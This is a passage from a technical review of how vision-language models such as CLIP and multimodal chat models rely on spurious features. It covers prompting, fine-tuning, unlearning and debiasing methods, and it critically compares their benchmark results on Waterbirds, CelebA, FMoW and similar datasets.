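| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A model that is right on 60% of the images would choose the right head about 98% of the time with 101 images. The user would then get that head's accuracy rather than the model's 60%. On Waterbirds-CC, this could be the 82.4% worst-group accuracy that DivDis achieves, since a head's accuracy doesn't depend on how the user chooses it.

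Below 50% accuracy, however, more images make the wrong choice more certain. This could easily happen because the heads disagree on the images where bird and background conflict, and CLIP often classifies those by the background. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

The table gives a rough idea of what might happen, based on the zero-shot accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured on Waterbirds and, again, the assumption of two perfect heads. The mix that Daniels and colleagues list for this benchmark has four landbirds on water for every waterbird on land.

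| Images on which the heads disagree | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Both, four to one | 47.7% | 79.0% |
| Both, weighted equally | 52.0% | 62.1% |

With the four-to-one mix, ResNet-50 would favour the background head, choosing it about 93% of the time from 1,001 images if its errors were independent. ViT-L/14 would choose the bird head, but partly because it tends to output "landbird" and most of these images show landbirds. If more than about 72% of them showed waterbirds on land, ViT-L/14 would choose the background head instead.

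Weighting the two kinds of disagreement equally removes this dependence on the mix. It requires no labels, because the heads' outputs separate the images into two sets. The bird head is then chosen if the model outputs "waterbird" more often on images that only the bird head classifies as waterbirds than on images that only the background head classifies as waterbirds. Both models pass this test, but ResNet-50 passes by a very small margin.

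The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic. A model is likely to make similar mistakes on pictures with similar scenery, so 101 images may provide much less information than 101 independent tests. If the errors on any two images had a correlation of 0.1, a model with 60% accuracy would choose correctly only about 73% of the time, and adding more images would hardly help.

Mistakes by the heads weaken the evidence too. If the bird head is right on a share $h$ of the images where the heads disagree, and its errors are independent of the model's, the two match on a share

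$$qh + (1-q)(1-h) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,(q-\tfrac{1}{2})(h-\tfrac{1}{2}).$$

With $q$ at 60% accuracy and $h$ at 90%, they agree on 58% of the images, and the chance of choosing correctly using 101 images falls from 98% to about 95%. If the head learned only a crude version of the concept, the two would agree on about half the images and the choice would be close to random.

Describing both candidates might help when the model relies on the same shortcut. Suppose prompts about birds match the background head on 52% of the images and the bird head on 48%, so the simple rule chooses the wrong head. If prompts about the background match the background head on 90%, the best pairing of the two descriptions with the two heads would still assign "bird" to the bird head. On HappyFaces, the user could describe both a smiling face and the written word "HAPPY", which might help because CLIP tends to respond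 to words written in images. But the user would have to know what the other head had learned, perhaps by looking at some of the images on which the heads disagree.

A user who looks at those images could also label one of them. For choosing between two good heads, one label from someone who knows the concept is probably more reliable than hundreds of outputs from a model that may rely on the same shortcut. A description would save effort mainly when nobody is available to look at the images, or when there are too many sets of classifiers for a person to check.

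## Can a multimodal chat model be told which feature to use?

CLIP gives a photograph the same embedding whatever the user wants to know about it. But a multimodal chat model takes a written instruction along with the photograph, so a user can ask about the bird in one message and the scenery in the next. In a typical design, an image encoder (often CLIP's own) turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the instruction. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

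The instruction can name a feature to ignore, as in "Identify the bird and ignore the scenery". If the model still answers "landbird" for a waterbird on land, it may have misinterpreted the instruction, perhaps by taking "landbird" to mean any bird on land. Or it may have interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to detect or use the bird's features. Clearer wording or a clarifying question from the model could fix a misinterpretation but wouldn't improve the model's vision.

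### Shape or texture

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested whether a prompt can change which feature a chat model uses. They used 1,200 images that give one object the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Each model had to choose among 16 object names. The measure was shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that matched either feature:

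$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

People have a shape bias of 96% when nobody tells them which feature to use, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and about 60% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. The chat models date from 2023 and early 2024, and all but one scored between 53% and 74% when asked a neutral question.

The researchers then asked the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape. To find stronger prompts, they had a language model write new ones and gave it the results of each attempt. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias was 68% with the neutral question, and the best prompts lowered it to 49% or raised it to 72%. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would have reached 0% and 100%. Even this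 range may be slightly too wide, because the search used the same images as the final measurement.

InternVL could recognise objects by shape or texture when the other was missing. Shuffling small patches of the image, which destroys shape but keeps texture, lowered the model's shape bias to 6%. Adding noise, which hides texture, raised it to 92%. Both changes made the model less accurate.

The wording may explain some of the resistance. "Identify the primary texture" is an odd request when the possible answers are "cat" and "elephant", and a model could reasonably name the object whose texture it was asked to describe. People don't follow such instructions perfectly either. Gavrikov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

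### Familiar objects with an altered part

A question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" leaves much less room for misinterpretation. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models such questions about altered pictures of familiar things, including a puma with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes and a chessboard with a piece missing. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17.1% on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures were the ones that would be right for the familiar version, such as four legs for the puma.

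Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised the average to 18.9%. Asking them to check their answers raised it to 19.8%. GPT-5, which the researchers tested later without either instruction, scored 30.7%.

A more specific hint had a much larger effect on one model. For the animal pictures, the researchers gave two labelled examples and added that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but the model still rarely counted the legs correctly.

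Vo and colleagues also looked for where the information gets lost. They trained a linear classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small chat model, and it could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy. The complete chat model scored 49.7%, about chance, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The encoder's output apparently contained the leg count, but the language model didn't use it.

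That conclusion needs some caution because the five-legged animals probably came from an image editor, as in the main test, and the linear classifier may have detected traces of editing instead of an extra leg. The chat model also scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where prior knowledge could not suggest the answer, so some of its errors on animals may be ordinary counting errors.

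### Results from 2026

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models' averages are higher than in the 2025 test, but the pictures and question format also changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

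The researchers then warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The same warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting correctly.

The main tests ran with reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. No published test of this kind seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning turned on, and they may do considerably better.

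Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so naming the object did not cause the errors. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal prompts the familiar answer. Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the relevant parts 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it didn't. Increasing the attention to those parts raised average accuracy across the 14 open models by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention seems to explain only part of the failure.

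Telling a model where to look is another option, but the evidence is mixed. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts about specific areas of the image can remove the bias in two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL. Vo and colleagues found no significant improvement when they asked models to locate the objects before counting them.

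### Questions with a misleading feature

Pictures of altered animals test whether a model answers according to what is normal rather than what the picture shows. In the waterbird problem, the model is instead misled by something else in the picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from real errors of this second kind. (The first author is not the Yang who fine-tuned CLIP on Waterbirds.) In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

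The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and ten generated pictures that contained the feature.

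The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original photographs, slightly below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Scores on the photographs are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. The reviewers attributed fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's errors to spurious features, so the benchmark shows that such errors exist but not that they are common.

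Yang and colleagues then tried a prompt that warned the model of possible spurious features and asked it to describe these features and then answer without relying on them. They compared this prompt with one that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Photographs, plain prompt | Photographs, step-by-step reasoning | Photographs, warning | Ordinary questions, plain prompt | Ordinary questions, warning |
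|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 80.5% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 70.2% | 72.2% |

The warning raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points and had little effect on ordinary questions. Reasoning alone can't explain most of this gain, since the step-by-step prompt helped only GPT-4o. The warning did not name the misleading feature, so the models could often work out for themselves what to ignore. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, because even the best accuracy was only about 10 points above guessing. But the improvement is much larger than the two points that Vo and colleagues obtained by telling models to rely on the image. A model can easily notice and ignore an umbrella, but after ignoring what it knows about pumas, it still has to count the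 legs.

### Training models to ignore misleading features

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures improved accuracy more than any prompt did. Yang and colleagues trained the models on some of the 124 correlations and tested them on others, so the models could not succeed by memorising particular features. Accuracy on the test photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama 3.2 11B. Each test set had only about 25 photographs, but the figures are averages over five different splits.

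However, the training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to attend more to the whole scene, and that some of their normal accuracy comes from shortcuts. Another possibility is that the models learned to reject the most obvious answer, because it was wrong in every training example. Adding ordinary questions to the training data made this drop smaller but also lowered accuracy on the test photographs, to 64.8% for Qwen.

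*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method, PURGE, that aims to remove the association between an object and its surroundings without damaging the model's ability to recognise the object. Its most successful version trains on two sets of pictures. The retain set shows an object without its usual surroundings, and the forget set shows the surroundings without the object. For each picture, the model must answer whether the object is present. If $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" and $P_0$ is the probability before training, the loss is

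$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log P_\theta\big] + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta}{P_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The first term keeps "yes" likely when the object is present, and the second makes it less likely when only the surroundings are present. With $\beta = 1$, the logarithm in the second term starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once the probability is a tenth of its original value. It can't go below zero, so there is soon little to gain from lowering the probability further. A simpler version uses $\log P_\theta$ for the forget set, but that term has no lower limit and can make training unstable.

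The test set for PURGE is divided into four groups by whether the object is present and whether its usual surroundings are present. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. In a separate test on pictures of the surroundings without the object, the original model reported the missing object 56% to 65% of the time. After training with one of PURGE's three versions, the rate was 12% to 23%.

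On three other benchmarks, fewer than 1% of LLaVA's answers changed from right to wrong. But all three test for missing objects, misdescribed details or spurious features, so they do not show whether PURGE avoids the loss on ordinary questions that Yang and colleagues found. The exact gains are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 71.9% and 78.3% for what appears to be the same trained model on the same benchmark. PURGE depends on an object detector to sort the pictures, and the paper acknowledges that the method may work less well when an object is hard to separate from its surroundings.

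### Giving the instruction to the image encoder

Training of this kind decides in advance what the model should ignore, so it is less flexible than an instruction. Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalLens*, instead trained image encoders to take an instruction, so that one picture can have a different embedding for each question. Their training data consist of an image, an instruction and an answer. A picture of a dog, for example, might come with "What is the dog wearing?" and a description of its clothes, or with a question about its breed. For image $x_i$, instruction $q_i$ and answer $y_j$, the similarity is

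$$S_{ij} = \phi(x_i, q_i) \cdot \phi_T(y_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_T$ is a fixed text encoder. Training uses the same kind of loss as CLIP's. Some batches contain the same picture with several instructions, and a single embedding for that picture could not match all the different answers well.

Hsieh and colleagues built two versions. One adds the instruction to CLIP's image encoder as an extra input, and the other turns a chat model into an encoder by training it to produce an embedding instead of a written answer. They compared both with ordinary CLIP on simple images of coloured shapes, covering every combination of four colours and four shapes. The task was to find other images with the same colour, the same shape or both. A score of 100 means every matching image ranked ahead of all the others.

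| Encoder | Same colour | Same shape | Same colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 90.2 | 99.4 |
| FocalLens, from CLIP | 87.3 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| FocalLens, from a chat model | 99.9 | 82.6 | 98.9 |

CLIP's embeddings group these images mostly by shape, and users can't ask for colour instead. When given an instruction, both new encoders did far better on colour, although the chat-model version did worse than CLIP on shape. GALS can't separate these two features.

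An encoder that followed the instruction perfectly would also solve the two-axis example. When asked about the bird, it would move the waterbird on land from (0.6, −0.8) to (1, 0). Its similarity to the waterbird prompt at (0.6, 0.8) would then be 0.6, and the output would be correct even though the prompt's vector still has a water component. But coloured shapes are an easy case, because both features are plainly visible and neither is evidence of the other. An encoder that learned about birds from ordinary photographs could still treat water as evidence of a waterbird, even when the instruction asks only about the bird.

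### Finding associations that nobody anticipated

A user has to know that a feature matters before telling a model to ignore it. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for such features in CLIP and similar encoders, without class labels or a list of candidate features. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the things mentioned in each caption. The encoder then ranks the images by similarity to a query. If something appears much more often in the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, the encoder probably associates it with the query.

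When the researchers searched a collection of faces for "good" with an encoder called AIMv2, smiling faces were overrepresented among the top results. They then removed the association by projection, the same basic operation Chuang and colleagues used for backgrounds. In a separate search for "person", they found 15 associations they could also check in a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there.

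The captioning model makes mistakes too, but Parent and colleagues prove that these need not affect the direction of the result. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in frequency between the top-ranked images and the whole collection, the expected difference in the captions is

$$\Delta_{\text{captions}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta.$$

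With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points. But the proof assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets of images. If the captioning model shares the encoder's association, it may mention smiles that aren't there more often in the top-ranked images. Suppose 30% of the faces are smiling in both sets, but $\beta$ is 0.2 among the top-ranked images and 0.1 overall. The captions would then show a difference of 7 points when the true difference is zero. Parent and colleagues got similar results with different captioning models, which makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since those models could share the same association.

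The method also can't determine which associations are spurious, since smiling would be a core attribute in a search for "happy".

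## How well do the methods compare on equal terms?

Papers that introduce a new method for correcting CLIP usually report that it outperforms earlier ones. A fair comparison would run all the methods on the same images, with the same models and class prompts. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attempt this for methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

Ideal words averages each class prompt over all the background descriptions. Orth-Cali is Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection, and PerceptionCLIP infers the setting before the class. RoboShot edits the image embedding using features listed by a language model, while TIE shifts it according to the image's background. DAT, or density-aware translation, rescales the scores using reference images. TIE* and DAT* use CLIP's predictions of the background instead of labels.

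Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the comparison covers chest X-rays from COVID-19 research and FMoW, a satellite dataset. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, with the patient's gender as the spurious attribute. FMoW has 62 kinds of building and land use, and the spurious attribute is the region of the world. The table gives worst-group accuracy for BiomedCLIP on the X-rays and for ViT-L/14 on the other datasets.

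| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | X-rays | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompts | 31.9% | 73.4% | 44.8% | 18.1% |
| Group prompts | 10.4% | 68.9% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
| Ideal words | 64.2% | 76.7% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| Orth-Cali | 58.9% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 19.5% |
| PerceptionCLIP | 54.1% | 78.7% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| RoboShot | 45.2% | 82.6% | 32.8% | 10.9% |
| TIE* | 61.6% | 82.0% | 50.2% | 19.8% |
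| TIE | 78.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% | 20.2% |
| DAT* | 79.8% | 84.9% | 72.4% | 18.6% |
| DAT | – | – | 65.2% | 27.8% |

The dashes mark two results where the published average, worst-group accuracy and gap don't add up. The mismatches are under half a point, so DAT's true scores are probably close to the 83% and 85% in the paper. The errors for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds are more serious. The paper lists RoboShot at 69.6% on the worst group and 96.1% on average, with a gap of 42.5 points. Lu and colleagues, who published the same comparison without DAT a year earlier, report 26.6% and 69.1%, which match that gap. The ResNet-50 figures for Orth-Cali and Ideal words also don't add up in the later paper, but they do in the earlier one, which gives 64.8% and 39.1%. Apart from these errors, the scores for existing methods are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from a single set of experiments.

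On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, every method except group prompts beat the class prompts, although RoboShot did worse than guessing. But the results depend on the model. With ResNet-50, RoboShot and TIE* both fell below the class prompts' 35.4%, one slightly and the other well below. With ALIGN, Lu and colleagues measured 47.5% for class prompts, 41.0% for RoboShot, 31.6% for PerceptionCLIP and 28.4% for Orth-Cali. TIE was the best method in that test, at 56.1%.

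Adila and colleagues examined why RoboShot failed on ALIGN. The model's embeddings for the descriptions of harmful and helpful features were nearly indistinguishable, so an edit based on them could not separate the background from the bird.

The differences on CelebA are smaller. With ViT-B/32, only RoboShot, TIE and TIE* improved on the class prompts' worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, and DAT scored 78.5%. If the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set, each of these figures has a standard error of about three points.

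### Why some methods do worse than class prompts

Ideal words, PerceptionCLIP and RoboShot all did much worse than class prompts on FMoW, probably partly because of the number of classes. The correct class has to outscore 61 others on FMoW but only one on Waterbirds, so a small disturbance can cause more errors. If an edit had an independent 1% chance of reversing each comparison, it would make 46% of the previously correct answers wrong.

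The region is also hard to describe. Water is visible in a photograph, but the prompt "over Oceania" doesn't correspond to any one thing in a satellite image. CLIP may associate it with vegetation or building styles, which are also evidence of how people use the land.

Lu and colleagues' simplified model helps to show what an imprecise description does to projection. Let the bird and background coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the class prompts give the background twice as much weight as the bird, which makes worst-group accuracy 33%. Let $\alpha$ be the ratio of bird to background in the description of the background. After projection, worst-group accuracy is

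$$\Phi\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\right) \ \text{if } \alpha < 0.5, \qquad \Phi\left(\frac{-(1+\alpha)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}\right) \ \text{if } \alpha > 0.5,$$

The table gives some examples. The figures for TIE assume that it has the true backgrounds and that both classes are equally common on each.

| $\alpha$ | Projection | TIE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 66% |

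Projection is better as long as the description is fairly precise. Once the description contains relatively more of the bird than the class prompts do, projection reverses the classifier. Lu and colleagues' published formula gives different scores for projection, but it appears to contain an error. In the formula, accuracy after a perfect projection depends on the bird's weight in the class prompts, but that weight can't matter when the bird is the only feature left.

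Another possible cause of the X-ray results is the similarity of the two class prompts, which differ only in saying "with" or "without" pneumonia. Their embeddings are probably close together, so a small edit could move many images from one class to the other. The scores for Ideal words fit this explanation, because average accuracy fell by only 5 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 21.

Each group also seems to contain very few X-rays, since several percentages match whole numbers of images in groups of 23 or 29. If those are the group sizes, TIE was right on 12 of 23 images and DAT on 15 of 23, so DAT's lead of 13 points comes from three images. RoboShot may still suit X-rays, since it improved the same model on a different X-ray dataset in Adila and colleagues' tests.

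Lu and colleagues' results on skin lesions differ again. Some of the benign lesions have coloured patches beside them, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 53.3% with RoboShot and to 65.9% with TIE, but fell to 21.4% with Orth-Cali.

### What the methods use besides words

The table compares methods with very different requirements. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) points out that Orth-Cali needs the user to know the spurious attribute, whereas RoboShot uses a language model to identify it. *PRISM* (2025) separates methods that use images for the correction from "data-free" ones, and classes RoboShot as data-free.

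| Method | Source of the spurious attribute | Images from the task | Labels | Adjustable settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal words | User | None | None | None |
| Orth-Cali | User | None | None | Strength of calibration, the same for both bird and face datasets |
| PerceptionCLIP | User or language model | None | None | Temperature |
| RoboShot | Language model | None | None | None |
| RoboShot with adaptation | Language model | Unlabelled training images and a validation set | Classes of about 100 or more validation images | Training settings for each dataset |
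| TIE* | User | Unlabelled images to set the size of the shift | None | None |
| TIE | User | As for TIE* | True background of every image it classifies | None |
| DAT* | User | Reference images for every group | Classes of the reference images | Three settings for each dataset |
| DAT | User | As for DAT* | Classes and backgrounds of the reference images | Three settings for each dataset |

DAT uses 224 reference images in total for Waterbirds, 160 for the X-rays and 512 for CelebA, with the CelebA images taken from the group-labelled validation set. FMoW has 310 combinations of class and region, so 50 images for each would make 15,500. DAT's gain of almost 10 points on FMoW therefore required far more information than TIE's gain of 2. When CLIP had to guess the regions of the reference images, nearly all of DAT's advantage disappeared.

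The main comparison lacks DAT's obvious competitor, a classifier trained on the same reference images. Dai and Joshi's linear classifier, trained on ViT-L/14 embeddings with group labels, scored 85.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds, though it may have used more images than DAT. Chuang and colleagues include Contrastive Adapter, which trains a small network on labelled images. With ViT-L/14, it scored 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA, compared with 68.8% and 76.1% for Orth-Cali, so labels were clearly useful in both cases.

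Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless call DAT zero-shot. They argue that the model never sees the task's images during training, and that DAT uses the reference images only to measure how each group's embeddings are spread. They also point out that competing methods use extra data, since TIE estimates its shift from the training images and RoboShot's optional adaptation step needs a validation set.

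If a method were zero-shot just because it changes no weights, a nearest-neighbour classifier would be zero-shot too, even though it depends entirely on labelled examples. Lu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a method that needs class labels is not zero-shot. That rules out DAT and DAT*, which need them. TIE qualifies, but a user would have to label the background of every new photograph. DAT is more accurately called "training-free", and only the methods that use no task images show what words can do alone.

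### Baselines and wording

Even the starting point varies between papers. These are published scores for ViT-L/14 with class prompts and no correction:

| Source | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adila and colleagues | 27.3% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | 31.9% | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| *PRISM* | 36.4% | 89.3% | 72.8% |
| An and colleagues | 44.6% | 90.6% | 77.4% |
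| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% |

The lowest and highest scores on Waterbirds are 18 points apart. RoboShot's corrected score of 45.2% is about the same as the uncorrected score in Chuang and colleagues' paper. Prompt wording accounts for some of the variation, since Adila and colleagues used "a landbird" and Lu and colleagues used "a photo of a landbird". But An and colleagues scored 13 points higher than Lu and colleagues with the same prompt, probably because An's team tested on the training images. Copies of ViT-L/14 can also differ in their training data.

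A method's gain over its own baseline may be easier to compare than its final score. Orth-Cali's scores with ViT-L/14 in Chuang and colleagues' paper and Lu and colleagues' paper differ by 10 points, but its gains are similar, at 24 and 27 points.

The wording of the background descriptions also matters. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write synonyms, then averaged the embeddings of five prompts for each background, such as "land", "forest", "mountain", "terrain" and "ground" for land. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues repeated the test with their own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

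| Method and model | One description | Five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| TIE*, ViT-B/32 | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| TIE*, ViT-L/14 | 61.6% | 61.5% |
| TIE*, ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 38.6% |
| DAT*, ViT-B/32 | 64.0% | 74.7% |
| DAT*, ViT-L/14 | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| DAT*, ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 69.0% |

DAT with known backgrounds changed by at most about 0.3 points, so the synonyms seem to help DAT* mainly by improving its guesses about which background each reference image shows.

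The gains came with a drop in average accuracy, from 82.3% to 78.8% for DAT* with ViT-B/32 and from 82.7% to 73.9% with ResNet-50. Ye and colleagues combine worst-group and average accuracy by taking their harmonic mean, which the synonyms raised from 72.0% to 76.7% for DAT* with ViT-B/32 but lowered from 72.0% to 71.3% with ResNet-50.

Adila and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed only "land" and "water" from the image embeddings. Replacing each word with an average over related concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 31.5% to 55.1% but lowered average accuracy from 87.1% to 78.8%.

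Changing the sentence around the description can also change which method scores best. With ViT-B/32, Orth-Cali scored 55.0% in Lu and colleagues' main test, 64.1% with only the name of the background, and 67.1% with a longer template that began "A photo with a spurious feature". PerceptionCLIP scored 59.8%, 23.4% and 46.2% with the same three wordings. TIE* scored 67.6% with the longer template, so both it and Orth-Cali beat DAT*'s 64.0% from the main comparison.

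Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that DAT* is the best method with either template. But for the longer template, their table repeats every method's score from the main comparison, so it probably does not contain a real test of that template.

### What the benchmarks can show

All these tests make the user's task easier than it would normally be. The researchers know which attribute is spurious, there is only one such attribute, and in Waterbirds and CelebA a word or two is enough to name it.

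The class can be harder to name than the spurious attribute. The CelebA task is to separate blond hair from everything else, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' prompt for the second class is "dark hair", which doesn't describe people with grey hair or bald people. Sarridis and colleagues instead used a list of prompts covering black, brown, red, grey and auburn hair, and baldness.

Images with several spurious attributes would be a harder test, because correcting for one may not be enough. Suppose the car adds 0.3 to the score for the right class, while a misleading background and a misleading object each subtract 0.4. Removing the background's effect still leaves a score of −0.1. Neither Lu and colleagues' comparison nor the later one includes UrbanCars, the benchmark that has both kinds of misleading feature.

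Each extra attribute also multiplies the number of groups. Two classes and five two-valued attributes make 64 groups. At 56 reference images per group, DAT would need 3,584 images, and some groups might have none available.

Worst-group accuracy can only expose failures in groups that someone has defined. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for failures hidden within larger sets of test images. Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, and researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues searched the new data for subsets where this relationship reverses and found coherent ones in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test images.

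MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports, from the same research, that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was high. The results show that a good average can hide a large failure, but not how often this would happen in an arbitrary subset, because the researchers searched for such reversals.

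The same could be true within these benchmarks' groups. "Waterbirds on land" combines birds in bamboo with birds in broadleaf forest, and a correction might work for only one of them. FMoW's groups are even broader, since each contains all 62 classes from one region. DAT's 27.8% is its accuracy in the worst region, and it might never correctly identify some kinds of building there.

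## When does a description itself remain ambiguous?

A description can fail because it is unclear, or because the model misreads words that are clear to people. To tell which, a user could ask a few other people which images fit the description. If they disagree, or agree on something the user didn't mean, the problem is the wording. If they agree with the user and the model doesn't, the problem is the model, although rephrasing may still help.

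### Words with several senses

Many class names have more than one meaning. *SemEval-2023 Task 1* (Raganato, Calixto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which systems were given an ambiguous word, one or two words of context and ten images, and had to pick the one image that showed the intended sense. In an example from *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026), the phrase is "bank erosion", and the images include an eroding riverbank and a piggy bank. Annotators chose context they thought was enough to identify the meaning, so most of the phrases should be clear to a person who knows the words.

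CLIP chose the right image for 60.5% of the 463 English phrases, compared with 10% for guessing. The best system reached 84.0%. It looked up definitions of the word, picked the one that best fitted the context, and used another large CLIP model to match the images. A multilingual version of CLIP did much worse in Italian (22.6%) and Farsi (28.5%). Not all the errors were confusions between senses, because the organisers also included wrong images from the same subject area, such as a zebra among the pictures for the bird sense of "crane".

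Expanding a short phrase into a sentence does not necessarily make its meaning clearer. Li, Shiue and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenters at SemEval-2023 Task 1*, used text generators to do this. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model scored 57.9% with the original phrases, 58.1% with sentences from the best generator and 53.8% with those from the worst. The best generator's sentences corrected 36 wrong answers but made 34 correct answers wrong. The researchers also translated the phrases into Chinese, which may have a different word for each meaning of an ambiguous English word, but the translations scored only 51.4%, partly because many were wrong. Averaging the scores from the original phrases, the sentences and the translations gave 63.9%, since the different versions led to different errors.

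Some phrases are clear only to specialists. A "breaking wheel" is a medieval torture device, but when Li and colleagues gave the phrase to Stable Diffusion, some of its pictures showed a rock band.

### Sentences with several structures

A sentence can be ambiguous even if every word in it has one meaning. In "a horse and a bird flying", the horse may or may not be flying. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026; not the Lee who developed DivDis and Clarify) contains 700 such sentences, each with two or three written interpretations, and an AI-generated picture for every interpretation, 1,503 in all. The model receives the ambiguous sentence and one picture, and has to choose the interpretation that fits the picture.

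A model that always preferred the same interpretation would still be right about half the time. The benchmark therefore also counts how often a model is right on every picture for a sentence. Gemma3-4B, a small open model, chose correctly for 51.0% of pictures but got every picture right for only 9.1% of sentences. The best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Source of the ambiguity | People, per picture | GPT-5.2, per picture | Gemini 3.1 Pro, per picture | Gemini 3.1 Pro, all pictures for a sentence |
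|---|---|---|---|---|
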